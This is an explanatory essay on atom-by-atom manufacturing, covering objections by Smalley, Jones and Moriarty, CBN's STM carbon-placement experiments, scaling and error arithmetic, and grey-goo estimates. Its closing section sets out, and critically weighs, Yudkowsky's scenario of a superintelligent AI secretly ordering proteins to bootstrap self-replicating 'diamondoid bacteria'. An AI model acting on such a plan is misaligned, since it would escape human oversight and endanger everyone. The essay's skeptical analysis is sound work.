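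Smalley's point about water was the weaker part of his case. By the 1980s chemists had found enzymes that keep working in nearly dry organic solvents, and single-celled algae called diatoms grow glass shells in seawater. His last point was stronger, because although the ribosome proves that positioning can steer a reaction, it is an enormous, intricate molecule that evolved to do one job. In 2003 there was hardly any evidence that a much simpler artificial tool could steer reactions on a solid in a vacuum.

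### Jones and Moriarty

Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty, physicists at British universities, raised more specific objections. Jones set out several in 2005 on his blog, *Soft Machines*.

Surfaces are one problem for building solid structures atom by atom. An atom deep inside silicon or diamond bonds to four neighbours, but an atom at the surface is missing some of them, and surface atoms often shift and bond to one another instead. On the silicon surface called Si(100), the atoms pair up into rows of "dimers". Much of a machine part a few nanometres wide is surface, so the part might settle into a different shape from the one designed. Drexler's designs avoid this by capping the spare bonds, usually with hydrogen, but a builder has to leave some bonds uncapped wherever the next piece will attach.

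Jones also doubted that small parts could hold their positions against thermal motion. Biological machines are soft and make use of the constant jostling, whereas Drexler's designs have to resist it by being stiff. If an arm holds a tool with stiffness *s*, heat shakes the tool sideways by a typical distance of

√(kT/s).

At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre typically shakes by 0.02 nanometres. Hydrogen atoms along a row of the capped Si(100) surface are 0.38 nanometres apart, so the tool would almost never be closer to a neighbouring atom than to its target. With a stiffness of 1 newton per metre, the typical shake is 0.064 nanometres, and at any given moment the tool has about one chance in 350 of being closer to a neighbour. At 4 kelvin, even the softer arm shakes by only 0.007 nanometres.

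Moriarty moves atoms with scanning probe microscopes at the University of Nottingham. In 2004 and 2005 he corresponded with Chris Phoenix, an advocate of molecular manufacturing, and complained that its supporters had simulations but no workable experimental procedure. He said they had not explained how to make a tool with a known arrangement of atoms at its end, or how to tell when a step had gone wrong.

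In 2008 he won a British research grant to test steps that Robert Freitas and Merkle had proposed for building diamond. His group did not get as far as building diamond, but in 2011 it reported tilting a silicon dimer from one side to the other by pushing on it, without any voltage.

### Earlier work with single atoms

A scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) holds a sharp metal tip just above a surface and applies a voltage. The current across the gap falls about tenfold for every 0.1 nanometres the gap widens, so the microscope can trace the bumps of single atoms. The tip can also move atoms. In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM reported spelling "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms, which were only loosely attached to the nickel beneath.

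Strong bonds are harder to control, but in 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan used a force microscope to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and put others back by mechanical contact alone.

Physicists have used another method to make working transistors from single phosphorus atoms. An STM current knocks selected hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface, and a gas then reacts with the bare spots. But the gas molecules arrive in random orientations, and the method has achieved atomic precision with only a few elements, including phosphorus and arsenic, according to *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025).

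They also describe the problem that had troubled Moriarty. Experimenters often prepare a metal tip by touching it to the surface, which leaves an unknown arrangement of atoms at its end. The tip is one of the two ingredients in the reaction, so a chemist using it does not know exactly what is reacting.

### Turning the microscope round

Barrera and colleagues work at CBN Nano Technologies, a subsidiary of the Canadian Bank Note Company. Freitas and Merkle are among their co-authors, and the Canadian government has partly funded the work. The company published little for years. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a blog post by one of the company's scientists, explains that the company had been filing patent applications instead of publishing journal articles.

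The company's method, inverted-mode STM, swaps the roles of the tip and the surface. The moving probe is a silicon pyramid with a flat top, and tall molecules scattered over a facing piece of silicon serve as the sharp tips.

To prepare the probe, the researchers etch a pyramid about 200 micrometres tall and heat it to 1,200°C for five minutes. The heating rounds the point and leaves a clean crystal terrace tens of nanometres across at its summit. They can repeat the treatment at least a dozen times, getting a fresh surface each time.

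The researchers build on this terrace. As the probe passes over a molecule, the current between them produces an image of the terrace and its rows of atoms. The same molecule can then react with the terrace, and the researchers inspect the result by moving the probe to another molecule. Changing tools therefore takes only a small sideways movement, and each new tool can reach the same atoms.

The molecule, called EAOGe-C₂I, is built around a small cage of carbon atoms arranged as in diamond, with a germanium atom at one corner. Three flexible legs bond to the silicon below and hold the molecule upright. Two carbon atoms stick up from the germanium, capped by an iodine atom. Removing the iodine leaves the outer carbon with an unpaired electron, which makes that carbon extremely reactive.

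In their first test, Barrera and colleagues used this bare carbon to pull single hydrogen atoms off the terrace. They set the voltage to zero and brought the surfaces together in steps of 0.05 nanometres. According to their calculations, the hydrogen has about 2 electronvolts less energy on the carbon than on the silicon, but at a larger distance it has to cross a barrier of 1.2 electronvolts to get there. At 4 kelvin, heat would practically never carry it across. When the surfaces are close enough, the barrier vanishes and the hydrogen transfers. The transfer succeeded in 27 of 28 trials.

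### One carbon transfer

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the same molecule to add carbon. They worked in a very high vacuum at 4 kelvin, on a terrace capped with hydrogen. A transfer takes six steps:

1. The researchers choose an upright molecule and use it to image a clean part of the terrace.
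2. A voltage pulse removes two hydrogen atoms from opposite sides of the trough between two rows of silicon, which leaves two silicon atoms with a spare bond each.
3. They move the molecule away from the site and raise the voltage until its iodine comes off.
4. They line up the bare carbon with the middle of the trough and set the voltage to zero.
5. They push the surfaces together and draw them apart, going 0.05 nanometres closer each time and taking an image after every attempt, until the image changes.
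6. They move to a fresh molecule and image the site.

In the simulations, the outer carbon first bonds to one of the two silicon atoms. As the surfaces separate, the bond between the germanium and the inner carbon stretches and breaks, so both carbon atoms stay on the terrace. The inner carbon then drops onto the other silicon atom, and the pair forms a bridge across the trough.

Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem could have made the experiment fail at this step. The germanium–carbon bond is calculated to be about one per cent stronger than the new silicon–carbon bond, which suggests that the carbon might well stay on the tool. In practice it nearly always comes off. The simulation of the whole movement reproduces the transfer, but comparing bond energies would not have predicted it reliably, so Moriarty had good reason to ask for experiments.

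The researchers can also lengthen a bridge by pressing a second bare tool against it. The new pair of carbon atoms joins the first to make a chain of four, still attached to the silicon at both ends.

### Four structures and their yields

Cowie and colleagues measured the success rate of each step in a small construction project. They made one bridge, added another beside it, lengthened one of the two, and then lengthened the other.

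| Structure | Successes | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One two-carbon bridge | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Two bridges side by side | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| One bridge lengthened to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Both bridges lengthened | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

The yield for each step counts only attempts that began with the previous structure correctly in place. If the steps are independent, about 70 per cent of attempts to make the final structure from scratch would succeed without repairs. The yields also exclude molecules that landed badly on the silicon, because the researchers recognise those in images and avoid them.

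In nine of the 351 attempts, the tool pulled off a nearby hydrogen atom instead of adding carbon, and in about one it seems to have removed a silicon atom. Attempts to lengthen the second bridge sometimes produced a different carbon structure, perhaps because the new carbon joined the neighboring chain.

The researchers' largest pattern was an X made of nine two-carbon bridges, or 18 carbon atoms. The bridges showed no visible change over days to weeks at 4 kelvin.

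An STM image shows where electrons are but does not directly identify the atoms, so the researchers had to infer what they had made. The evidence for the two-carbon bridge is good. The image matches a simulation, the tool's image changes as expected after each transfer, and the company can make the same feature by a different method. MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026), in *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, used electrons to knock the hydrogen off acetylene, a molecule with two carbon and two hydrogen atoms. They found three arrangements of the remaining carbon pair, one of which bridged the trough. Further pulses could switch the pair between these arrangements, but they never saw it turn back into acetylene.

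The four-carbon chain has no such cross-check, because nobody had reported the structure before. Its simulated image also contains a dark line that the real image lacks. Cowie and colleagues attribute this difference to limited resolution.

### Bare silicon and a better tool

In June 2026 the company released a companion preprint, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, about silicon with no hydrogen on it. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) pressed the same molecule against the centres of silicon dimers. The molecule left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts, or 54 per cent. It often pulled out a silicon atom instead. When the carbon transferred, it could settle in any of three positions.

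The contrast with the hydrogen-covered surface is large, though the 54 per cent includes any transfer of carbon and the 93 per cent includes only transfers that produced the intended bridge. Preparing the site evidently matters as much as aiming the tool, because the carbon has few other places to bond when hydrogen covers everything except two chosen atoms. On bare silicon, the researchers could control only about five steps in a row before the structure departed from the plan.

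They then redesigned the molecule as a tool for removing silicon. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the two-carbon head more tightly, and shortened the legs so that the molecule could attach to the surface in fewer ways. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 attempts at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Blue and colleagues call this "perfect selectivity", but 100 successes in 100 attempts are statistically compatible with a failure rate of almost 4 per cent.

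At 77 kelvin, the team cut an L-shaped pit by removing about ten silicon atoms one at a time. In another test, a step dislodged an extra silicon atom and left it loose on the surface. The researchers saw the atom in the next image and picked it up with another tool, a simple form of error correction.

### Smalley's and Jones's objections after the experiments

The 2026 experiments answer Smalley's two best-known objections for the reactions tested. The microscope controls only the position of one surface relative to the other. The crystal and the cage keep the surrounding atoms roughly in place without fingers, and the reaction needs no further control. The carbon also detaches from the tool. A biography of the CBN scientist Damian Allis, published in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, overstates the result when it credits the work with resolving the feasibility debate at the centre of nanotechnology.

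The redesigned tool also answers much of Smalley's later objection, his doubt that mechanical motion could select one reaction out of several. With the original molecule and a straightforward push, it often couldn't, but a small change to the molecule gave one result every time. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an account on a cryonics website that sides with Drexler, concludes that fat and sticky fingers are design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions. That seems right for these few reactions, but each new element or bonding arrangement will need its own tool, and some may have no good one.

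The experiments lend some support to Jones's point about surfaces. When Blue and colleagues removed silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the remaining atoms moved and formed a new dimer across the trough. In one case they appeared to rearrange while the microscope was scanning them. Simulations matched the final shapes, so designers may be able to plan for such changes. A hydrogen cap also prevents many of them. But only a few atoms rearranged, and they were on top of a large, stable crystal. Nobody has tested whether a free-standing part a few nanometres wide would keep its shape.

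The effect of thermal motion remains largely untested. CBN placed all its carbon at 4 kelvin, where even a floppy tool hardly moves. By the formula above, a tool with a stiffness of 1 newton per metre shakes by about 0.03 nanometres at 77 kelvin, roughly half as much as at room temperature, so the silicon removals at 77 kelvin are a useful partial test. Molecules and loose atoms also move across surfaces more easily when warm, which could spoil a half-finished structure even if the tool were perfectly steady. Biostasis argues that a factory could build parts in the cold for use at room temperature, much as chipmakers use vacuum chambers to make chips that work in air.

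The experiments also used a large laboratory microscope, whereas an assembler would have to position its tools with a molecule-sized arm. Each CBN molecule works only once before it needs replacing, and chemists make the molecules in bulk by ordinary synthesis. The company has made no device, machine part or assembler. It has built on silicon, so the diamond-building steps that Moriarty set out to test have still not been demonstrated.

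### Peer review and replication

All these results come from preprints by a company that hopes to sell the technology. Blue and colleagues disclose that every author works or has worked for CBN and that the company has filed patents on parts of the work. They do not publish the underlying data, which they treat as intellectual property, but they will consider reasonable academic requests for it.

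The company has begun to seek outside review. *Mechanosynthetic, atom-by-atom fabrication based on inverted-mode scanning tunneling microscopy and molecular tools*, a 2026 conference abstract by Blue, Ahmed and colleagues, lists the two 2025 preprints as submitted for peer review. *Enabling Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM*, Thanabalasingam's abstract for a talk on 25 June 2026, also lists the inverted-mode paper as submitted. By early October 2026, no journal version of the carbon or silicon results had been found, nor had a replication by another laboratory or a detailed response from Jones or Moriarty.

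Other laboratories should be able to replicate the work. The company has published its method for making the probes and the recipes for the molecules, and many university laboratories have low-temperature STMs, although they would need a special holder for the silicon probe. The most useful test would be for an outside group to repeat the two-carbon transfer and report every attempt, including those with badly attached molecules.

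### Building with proteins and DNA

Drexler originally proposed a different route to molecular manufacturing, in a 1981 paper that suggested designing new proteins that would fold into machine parts, then using the resulting machines to build better ones. Nobody could design such proteins at the time. In 2003, David Baker's group at the University of Washington made a protein with a shape not found in nature, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design.

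DNA is easier to design with because its pairing rules are simple. In 2006 Paul Rothemund introduced DNA origami, the folding method that Lv and colleagues later used to carry signals between their circuits. His shapes were about 100 nanometres wide, and he could add features to them about six nanometres apart. In 2010 Nadrian Seeman's group used an origami tile as a tiny assembly line. A DNA "walker" passed three stations, each of which could either add a gold particle to it or not, so the line could make eight different products.

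Chemists have also built a simple artificial counterpart to the ribosome. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester described a molecular ring that moves along a rod, picks up three amino acids in order and joins them into a chain. It is far slower than a real ribosome, but about 10¹⁸ copies worked at once and produced milligrams of the product.

| | Inverted-mode STM | DNA and proteins |
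|---|---|---|
| Working conditions | Vacuum, 4 to 77 K | Usually water, near room temperature |
| Precision | Chosen atoms on a crystal | Exact sequence in each chain; about 6 nm between features on origami |
| Copies made at once | One | Trillions or more |
| Size of product | Up to 18 added carbon atoms | Hundreds of thousands of atoms |
| Stiffness | That of silicon | Hundreds of times less than diamond |

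Stiffness matters because a soft arm in warm water shakes too much to pick out one atom from its neighbours by position alone. Enzymes avoid this problem by wrapping closely around the molecules they work on, so each enzyme suits only a narrow range of reactions.

DNA may be more useful to computing as scaffolding for harder materials. In 2020 Wei Sun and colleagues used DNA trenches to line up carbon nanotubes about 10 nanometres apart, close enough for dense transistors. The DNA sets the spacing, but the nanotubes are made beforehand in a high-temperature process.

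Drexler expected soft machines to build slightly stiffer ones, which would build stiffer ones still, until they could work with materials like diamond. No protein or DNA machine has yet assembled such a stiff solid bond by bond. Such a machine also could not simply use CBN's tools, because the tools' bare carbon tips would react with the surrounding water.

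## Could atom-by-atom building scale to tonnes of computing matter?

Atom-by-atom building could produce tonnes of material only with an enormous number of arms working at once. The usual proposal is to have the machines build more machines, but nobody has yet built the first such machine. The arithmetic doesn't rule the plan out, but error rates would have to be far below any that CBN has reported, and the plan looks much more feasible for a few tonnes than for the mass of a mountain.

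### How many arms?

A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. A single probe placing one atom a minute, roughly the pace of an automated microscope at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, would take about 10¹⁷ years to build that gram, or seven million times the age of the universe.

Drexler designed a molecular arm that would make about a million placements a second. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, points out that even at this speed, one such arm would take more than a billion years to build a gram. Building a gram in an hour would take about 1.4 × 10¹³ arms, and building a tonne in an hour would take a million times as many.

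The 14 trillion arms for the one-gram job would have a total mass of about a milligram, without their bases, power supplies and controls. Each arm contains about 4 million atoms, according to Freitas (2000) in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. It would handle its own weight in atoms every four seconds. The difficulty is making trillions of arms and keeping them all supplied and working correctly.

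### Errors

CBN's best carbon step worked 97 per cent of the time. A run of 100 such steps would finish without an error only about 5 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Merkle's molecular lock has 120,695 atoms. If each atom took one step, a builder would need to make fewer than one uncorrected error in about 170,000 steps to have an even chance of finishing a perfect lock.

Checking each step can let the builder correct many failures. If every failure were visible and harmless, the builder could try again, and 100 steps would take about 103 attempts on average. But some failures cause permanent damage, such as pulling out the wrong atom deep in a finished part. If one failure in a hundred did this, the chance of completing 100 steps would be about 97 per cent, but the chance of completing the lock would be less than one in 10¹⁶. Permanent errors still have to be rarer than one in 170,000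 steps.

Checking also takes time. CBN's researchers inspect their work with a microscope image, and a machine that paused for an image at each step could not make a million placements a second. Phoenix mostly avoids sensors and relies on predictable movements, which makes the factory simpler but its reliability entirely dependent on the chemistry.

Another method is to build small parts and throw away the bad ones. If each step succeeds 97 per cent of the time and the builder abandons each attempt at its first error, a good 100-step part takes about 670 steps on average. A product made of a thousand such parts would take about 670,000 steps, whereas building it in one unbroken run of 100,000 steps would essentially never succeed. The builder must be able to recognise bad parts and join good ones reliably.

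Living cells show that layers of checking can work at this scale. The enzyme that copies DNA picks a wrong base about once in 100,000 tries. Proofreading and later repair reduce the error rate to about one in a billion. But this chemistry evolved for DNA, and a factory would need its own checks for each kind of structure it built.

Background radiation can also break finished machines. Phoenix adopts Drexler's estimate that it has up to a 3 per cent chance per year of damaging a cubic micrometre of molecular machinery. At the 3 per cent rate, a cube five micrometres wide with no spare parts would have a 98 per cent chance of failing in its first year. Phoenix's factory design therefore groups the fabricators, the machines that place atoms, into modules with 8,192 working and 4,930 in reserve.

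At the same rate, a kilogram of computing matter as dense as diamond would take up to 270,000 damaging hits a second. Few of them would matter to a computer that could route work around dead regions, as memory chips already do with spare rows of cells. But after ten years, about a quarter of the computer's cubic micrometres would have been hit.

### A factory on a table

Phoenix starts the design by assuming that a working fabricator about 200 nanometres wide already exists. Each fabricator makes one block of its own size, containing up to 1.4 billion atoms. Larger machinery joins eight blocks into one twice as wide, then joins eight of those, and so on. After 19 rounds, 1.44 × 10¹⁷ blocks form a cube 10.5 centimetres wide with a mass of about four kilograms.

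This branching arrangement means no machine handles anything much smaller than itself, and thousands of fabricators can follow the same instructions. The factory would be about a metre wide but weigh only about nine kilograms, because most of it is empty space.

He estimates that one round of production would take three hours, a figure he calls "plausible, though not defensible". Each fabricator would have to place about 130,000 atoms a second, nearly eight million times the Oak Ridge rate.

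The energy estimate is similarly rough. Friction, chemistry and control add up to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per atom, which he rounds up to 10⁻¹⁷, or 140 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. The factory would give off about 200 kilowatts of heat while running, and removing it would take nearly two litres per second of coolant containing tiny ice capsules.

On these figures, a one-gigawatt power station could supply enough energy to build about 170 tonnes of material a day. If every operation erased a bit, the same station could run only seven grams of the million-atom logic elements at full speed. If factories like this worked, power and cooling would limit computing long before they limited manufacturing.

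Phoenix expects the products to include computers. He estimates that a cubic millimetre of molecular machinery using two watts could match the Earth Simulator, the fastest supercomputer at the time, which filled a large building and used 13 megawatts.

### Sixty doublings

No existing industry could make 10¹⁷ fabricators one at a time, so the first would have to make a second, those two would make two more, and so on. Sixty doublings would turn a trillionth of a gram, about the mass of a bacterium, into a tonne.

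| Machine or organism | Time per doubling | Time for 60 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas's smallest replicator | 100 seconds | 1.7 hours |
| Fastest bacteria | 15 to 20 minutes | 15 to 20 hours |
| Drexler's manufacturing system | 17 minutes | 17 hours |
| Phoenix's growing factories | 15 to 18 hours | 38 to 45 days |

Of these examples, only the bacteria exist. Phoenix calculates that growing his full factory from a single assembler would take at least 40 days "if every design works correctly the first time". He cannot estimate the time for debugging and redesign, which could be far longer. Doubling also does not shorten the time needed to build the first working machine.

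Bacteria show why the last column shouldn't be taken literally. If one bacterium and its descendants kept doubling every 20 minutes, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. This never happens because they run out of food, and a population of machines would run into limits too.

Freitas estimates that the smallest self-sufficient replicator would contain about 70 million atoms and copy itself in about 100 seconds. Arms that moved a hundred times faster might cut this to one second, but they would give off much more heat, and hotter machines make more mistakes. In an example he takes from Drexler, a molecular force sensor gives a wrong reading 0.2 per cent of the time at room temperature and 16 per cent at 1,000 kelvin.

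Drexler estimates that ordinary, wasteful chemistry would use about 100 megajoules of energy per kilogram of product, a fifth of Phoenix's figure. At that rate, machines that double every 1,000 seconds would draw 100 kilowatts per kilogram of their mass, and a tonne of them would need a small power station. If they were twice as dense as water, they would use around 200 times as much power per cubic metre as the most active living tissue Freitas cites. A solar-powered machine one micrometre in radius, floating in the air, would need 3 to 15 hours just to collect the energy for one copy of itself.

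A self-replicating machine can copy itself no faster than it can gather its scarcest ingredient. Freitas compares three published designs for molecular machine parts with the composition of living things and rock, and finds that sulphur would limit replication most. A machine that had to gather its own sulphur might take up to 41 times as long to copy itself. A designer could probably use less sulphur, but the example shows why a machine with a fast arm could still replicate slowly.

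Feedstock should be less of a problem in a factory with purified supplies. CBN's tool molecules each deliver two carbon atoms and then need replacing, so adding a gram of carbon would use up 2.5 × 10²² of them. Chemists could make that amount, about a twenty-fourth of a mole, in ordinary flasks, but the slow part is positioning the molecules.

A replicator must also be able to make all of its own parts, a requirement engineers call closure. A factory that could make everything except its motors would grow only as fast as someone delivered motors. Phoenix tries to make closure easier by using few designs, mostly plain diamond blocks with no detail finer than about a nanometre, but he has to assume that the fabricator can build a copy of itself.

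### Factories or free-living replicators?

Early accounts of molecular manufacturing often pictured swarms of free-living assemblers. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that such machines might outcompete living things and reduce the biosphere to dust within days, a scenario now known as "grey goo". He later thought that nobody had a good reason to build them. In their 2004 paper, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, Phoenix and Drexler argue that factories could grow just as fast without machines that could copy themselves in the wild.

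A fixed factory is also easier to engineer than a free-living replicator. The factory gets pure ingredients through a pipe, power through a cable and instructions from a computer. A replicator would have to find and process its own raw materials, generate its own power and carry its own instructions. If it built with highly reactive carbon fragments like CBN's, it would also need to keep air and water out of its interior while taking raw materials in. Few customers would want its products, which would mostly be copies of itself.

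Someone might still deliberately build a replicator that could consume the biosphere, whose living things would supply it with both carbon and fuel. Freitas calculates that if copying took 100 seconds and nothing else interfered, a single replicator and its copies could do this in about two hours. Wind would need about a month to carry the copies around the world from one site, but an attacker could release replicators at many sites at once.

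Waste heat is a firmer limit. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, replicators that warmed the Earth by no more than about 4°C would need around 20 months. Faster replicators would cause more warming, and satellites could detect them sooner. Freitas concludes that defenders would have time to respond if they kept watch.

That conclusion depends heavily on the energy figure. Drexler thought nearly reversible chemistry might waste only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, at which the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water in the organisms being consumed. Freitas knew of no design nearly that efficient. His defence also assumes that the defenders have molecular machines as good as the attacker's.

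He recommended an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and replicate on their own. The Foresight Institute, founded to promote and prepare for nanotechnology, had already considered the subject. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* traces the institute's safety guidelines from discussions in the 1990s to a formal version in 1999–2000.

### What ordinary matter supplies

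Rock contains almost no usable energy, so molecular machines could get far less from it than from a forest. Freitas estimates that natural radioactivity in the crust releases less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, whereas molecular machines would typically need at least 100,000 watts. Most rocks have also already reacted with oxygen, so they won't burn. Machines turning rock into computers would therefore need another source of energy.

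The supply of chemical elements is also a constraint. The crust is mostly oxygen and silicon and only 0.032 per cent carbon by weight, so a tonne of carbon would require about 3,100 tonnes of average rock. In practice a factory would use coal or limestone, in which carbon is far more concentrated, and an industrial country could easily supply a few thousand tonnes of carbon. But all the crust's carbonate rock, by far the largest store Freitas lists, contains only about 10¹⁹ kilograms of carbon, or roughly 1/600,000 of the Earth's mass.

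Converting most of a planet would require using silicon or another plentiful element. Quartz, the simplest compound of silicon and oxygen, releases 911 kilojoules per mole when it forms from its elements. Splitting it takes at least that much energy, or about 15 megajoules per kilogram of quartz. Because more than half of that weight is oxygen, each kilogram of silicon takes at least 32 megajoules, almost the same as extracting a kilogram of carbon from carbon dioxide.

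Splitting a few tonnes takes little energy, less than a tenth of Phoenix's estimate for assembling the product, but splitting a whole world would take an enormous amount. If the Moon were made of quartz, machines that used all the sunlight falling on it with perfect efficiency would need about 2.7 million years to split it. A more realistic composition wouldn't change this much, because other common lunar minerals take broadly similar amounts of energy.

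Freitas considered a smaller version, in which machines made from silicon, aluminium, iron and other common elements spread over bare rock like lichen. He assumed that they covered all the Earth's land, turned 30 per cent of the sunlight into useful work and used 100 megajoules for each kilogram they converted. At that rate, they would convert the top centimetre of the land in 2.6 years.

A builder might save energy by using minerals such as sapphire and quartz as they occur naturally, since they are already strong and stiff. The parts that conduct electricity would still need other materials, and nobody has shown how to assemble a computer from such minerals atom by atom.

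### Chip factories already make tonnes

A molecular factory would have to beat the existing chipmaking industry. Silicon producers shipped about 12 billion square inches of wafers in 2024, or nearly eight square kilometres, weighing about 14,000 tonnes. Nearly all of that mass is mechanical support. If the transistors occupy the top 100 nanometres, the silicon that does the switching weighs only about two tonnes.

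Chip factories work quickly because they deposit many atoms at once instead of placing them individually. In atomic layer deposition, a gas reacts with a surface until it has covered every available site, then a second gas reacts with the first layer. One layer across a 12-inch wafer contains about 5 × 10¹⁷ atoms, and a cycle can take a few seconds. Matching that rate would take a hundred billion of Drexler's arms.

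Chipmaking is expensive per kilogram. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, earned about $90 billion in 2024 from roughly 13 million 12-inch wafers, or about $7,000 each. Each wafer weighs about 130 grams, so the price is around $55,000 a kilogram. The company uses roughly 2,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity per wafer.

| | Output | Electricity per kilogram | Status |
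|---|---|---|---|
| CBN's microscope | 18 carbon atoms in its largest pattern | – | Laboratory work, 2026 |
| Tabletop factory | 4 kg in three hours | 140 kWh | Phoenix's design, 2003 |
| Chipmaking, whole wafers | 14,000 tonnes a year | About 16,000 kWh | Industry, 2024 |
| Chipmaking, switching layer only | About 2 tonnes a year | About 120 million kWh | Industry, 2024 |

If Phoenix's estimate were right, a molecular factory would use nearly a million times less energy per kilogram of working parts. That gap explains the idea's appeal, but the comparison is between a design on paper and the electricity use of a real company. The design also doesn't account for making the feedstock, which would have to be very pure.

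Advocates expect self-building factories to be cheap as well. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* argues that a chip plant can't make another chip plant, so each generation of production lines costs more, whereas a molecular factory could make its successor for about the price of anything else it makes. Potatoes support the argument, since they are far more intricate than chips but grow from other potatoes and sell for a dollar or two a kilogram.

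The comparison with chips is weaker than it looks. A leading chip plant now costs $20 billion or more, but the price of a transistor fell for decades because each plant's output grew faster than its cost. A self-copying factory would still need designers, who would have to recover the cost of developing the first factory.

### Atlant 3D and Atomic Machines

Two companies now sell or plan to sell equipment or products under the banner of atomic-scale manufacturing, and neither places individual atoms.

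Atlant 3D's machines deposit extremely thin layers of material only where a user wants them, a local version of the layer-by-layer process that chipmakers use. *ATLANT 3D Scales Atomic-Level Additive Manufacturing for Chips and AI* reports that its new machine, the Nanofabricator Pro, is meant for research, not for mass-producing chips. The company says it can handle more than 450 materials. A laboratory could use it to make small samples of many candidate materials, test them and choose the next batch.

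That is a sensible use for a slow but flexible machine. In July 2026 the company announced that a large AI computing company, which it did not name, had ordered a smaller model. It has hired an American manufacturer to build the machines in greater numbers, but has not said how many it plans to make. "Atomic" here refers to the thickness of the layers, which the machine controls precisely, but it does not choose a site for each atom as CBN's tools do.

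Atomic Machines, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, announced itself on 7 October 2026 after six years of secrecy. Popa (2026), in *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a 50-microsecond switch*, reports the company's claim that its Matter Compiler can build tiny machines directly from code, without moulds or masks. The company says the system measures and corrects every step as it works, which is the right approach to the error problem. Its first product is a relay for data centres that the company says cuts off power in 50 microseconds.

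The Vanguard USA's *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a fast relay* found no independent test data for these claims. Atomic Machines says it is shipping the relay to early customers for evaluation but has not named them.

On a recruitment page, Atomic Machines calls its work the "first move on the long journey" to making everything by assembling matter at the molecular level. The smallest features it claims are a few micrometres wide, and a silicon cube five micrometres wide contains about six trillion atoms. To work with single atoms, the company would have to make its features more than ten thousand times smaller, and at that size it would need a different way to hold and join parts.

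## Would AI bring such manufacturing sooner, and would an intelligence explosion need it?

AI would probably bring molecular manufacturing sooner because it can already do much of the research's design, simulation and instrument control, though it does much less to shorten the experiments. An intelligence explosion, if one is possible, could begin on ordinary chips, and molecular manufacturing would then be one of its later products.

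### From proteins to nanomachines in a week

Yudkowsky described a fast route in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). A superintelligent AI works out how proteins fold, designs some that will assemble themselves into a simple machine, and orders them from commercial laboratories. That machine builds a better one, and so on, until one can work with individual atoms. Yudkowsky imagined that this might take about a week after the AI solved protein folding.

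He returned to the idea in *AGI Ruin* (2022), where the end products are "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. He presented this scenario as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, since it might well find a better route.

The stages resemble the protein route that Drexler proposed in 1981. Yudkowsky added the fast timeline, which depends on nearly every design working the first time. A week allows time for one or two deliveries from a laboratory, but hardly any for finding out why a batch failed.

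In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold began predicting the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as experiments could measure them, but no molecular factory followed. This suggests that predicting protein shapes was not the main obstacle to building one. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because AlphaFold is not the superintelligence he had in mind.

### titotal's investigation

*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), by a pseudonymous computational physicist, compares the scenario with the laboratory record. It begins with the word "diamondoid", which chemists use for a family of diamond-like cage molecules, but which advocates of molecular manufacturing use for any very stiff, strongly bonded solid, even sapphire.

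Freitas and Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s to build a molecular factory. They planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, assemble complex structures with it and run many tools in parallel, all by 2023, and to have factories on sale by 2030. When titotal reviewed the collaboration's list of publications, all of them appeared to be theoretical or computational.

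One of the papers simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. Germanium atoms at two corners of a carbon cage held the pair. Lowering the pair onto the diamond released about 3 electronvolts, so the new bonds would form readily. But the carbon had less energy on the tool than on the diamond, so it tended to stay on the tool when the tool pulled away. The germanium tool failed to deposit the pair in four out of five runs, and a silicon version failed every time.

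A later paper reported that the germanium tool worked every time in a more advanced simulation. An AI that had only these papers would have had trouble telling which result to believe. The first paper also found that two tools could fuse if they touched, or one could pull hydrogen off the other.

Moriarty's group was the only experimental team in the collaboration. He told titotal that the group had spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poor images. When the microscope's tip lost the right arrangement of atoms, the researchers had to move it to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. They eventually switched to silicon, where they could usually repair the tip on the spot.

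titotal guessed that molecular manufacturing was at least 60 years away at the 2023 rate of research, if it was possible at all. Moriarty agreed that Yudkowsky's scenario was remote: "Marauding swarms of nanobots won't be with us anytime soon."

CBN's experiments on silicon have made part of this assessment out of date. The 2023 post called diamond mechanosynthesis "fairly dead" and said that placing a single carbon pair had proved too hard. CBN has since placed hundreds of pairs on silicon, using a tool that also holds the carbon by a germanium atom. The field had looked dead partly because CBN had published little.

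CBN's capped, replaceable tools also avoid premature reactions and slow tip repairs, two of the practical problems. titotal had suggested that the collaboration might have produced something useful if it had studied silicon as well as diamond, which turned out to be a good guess.

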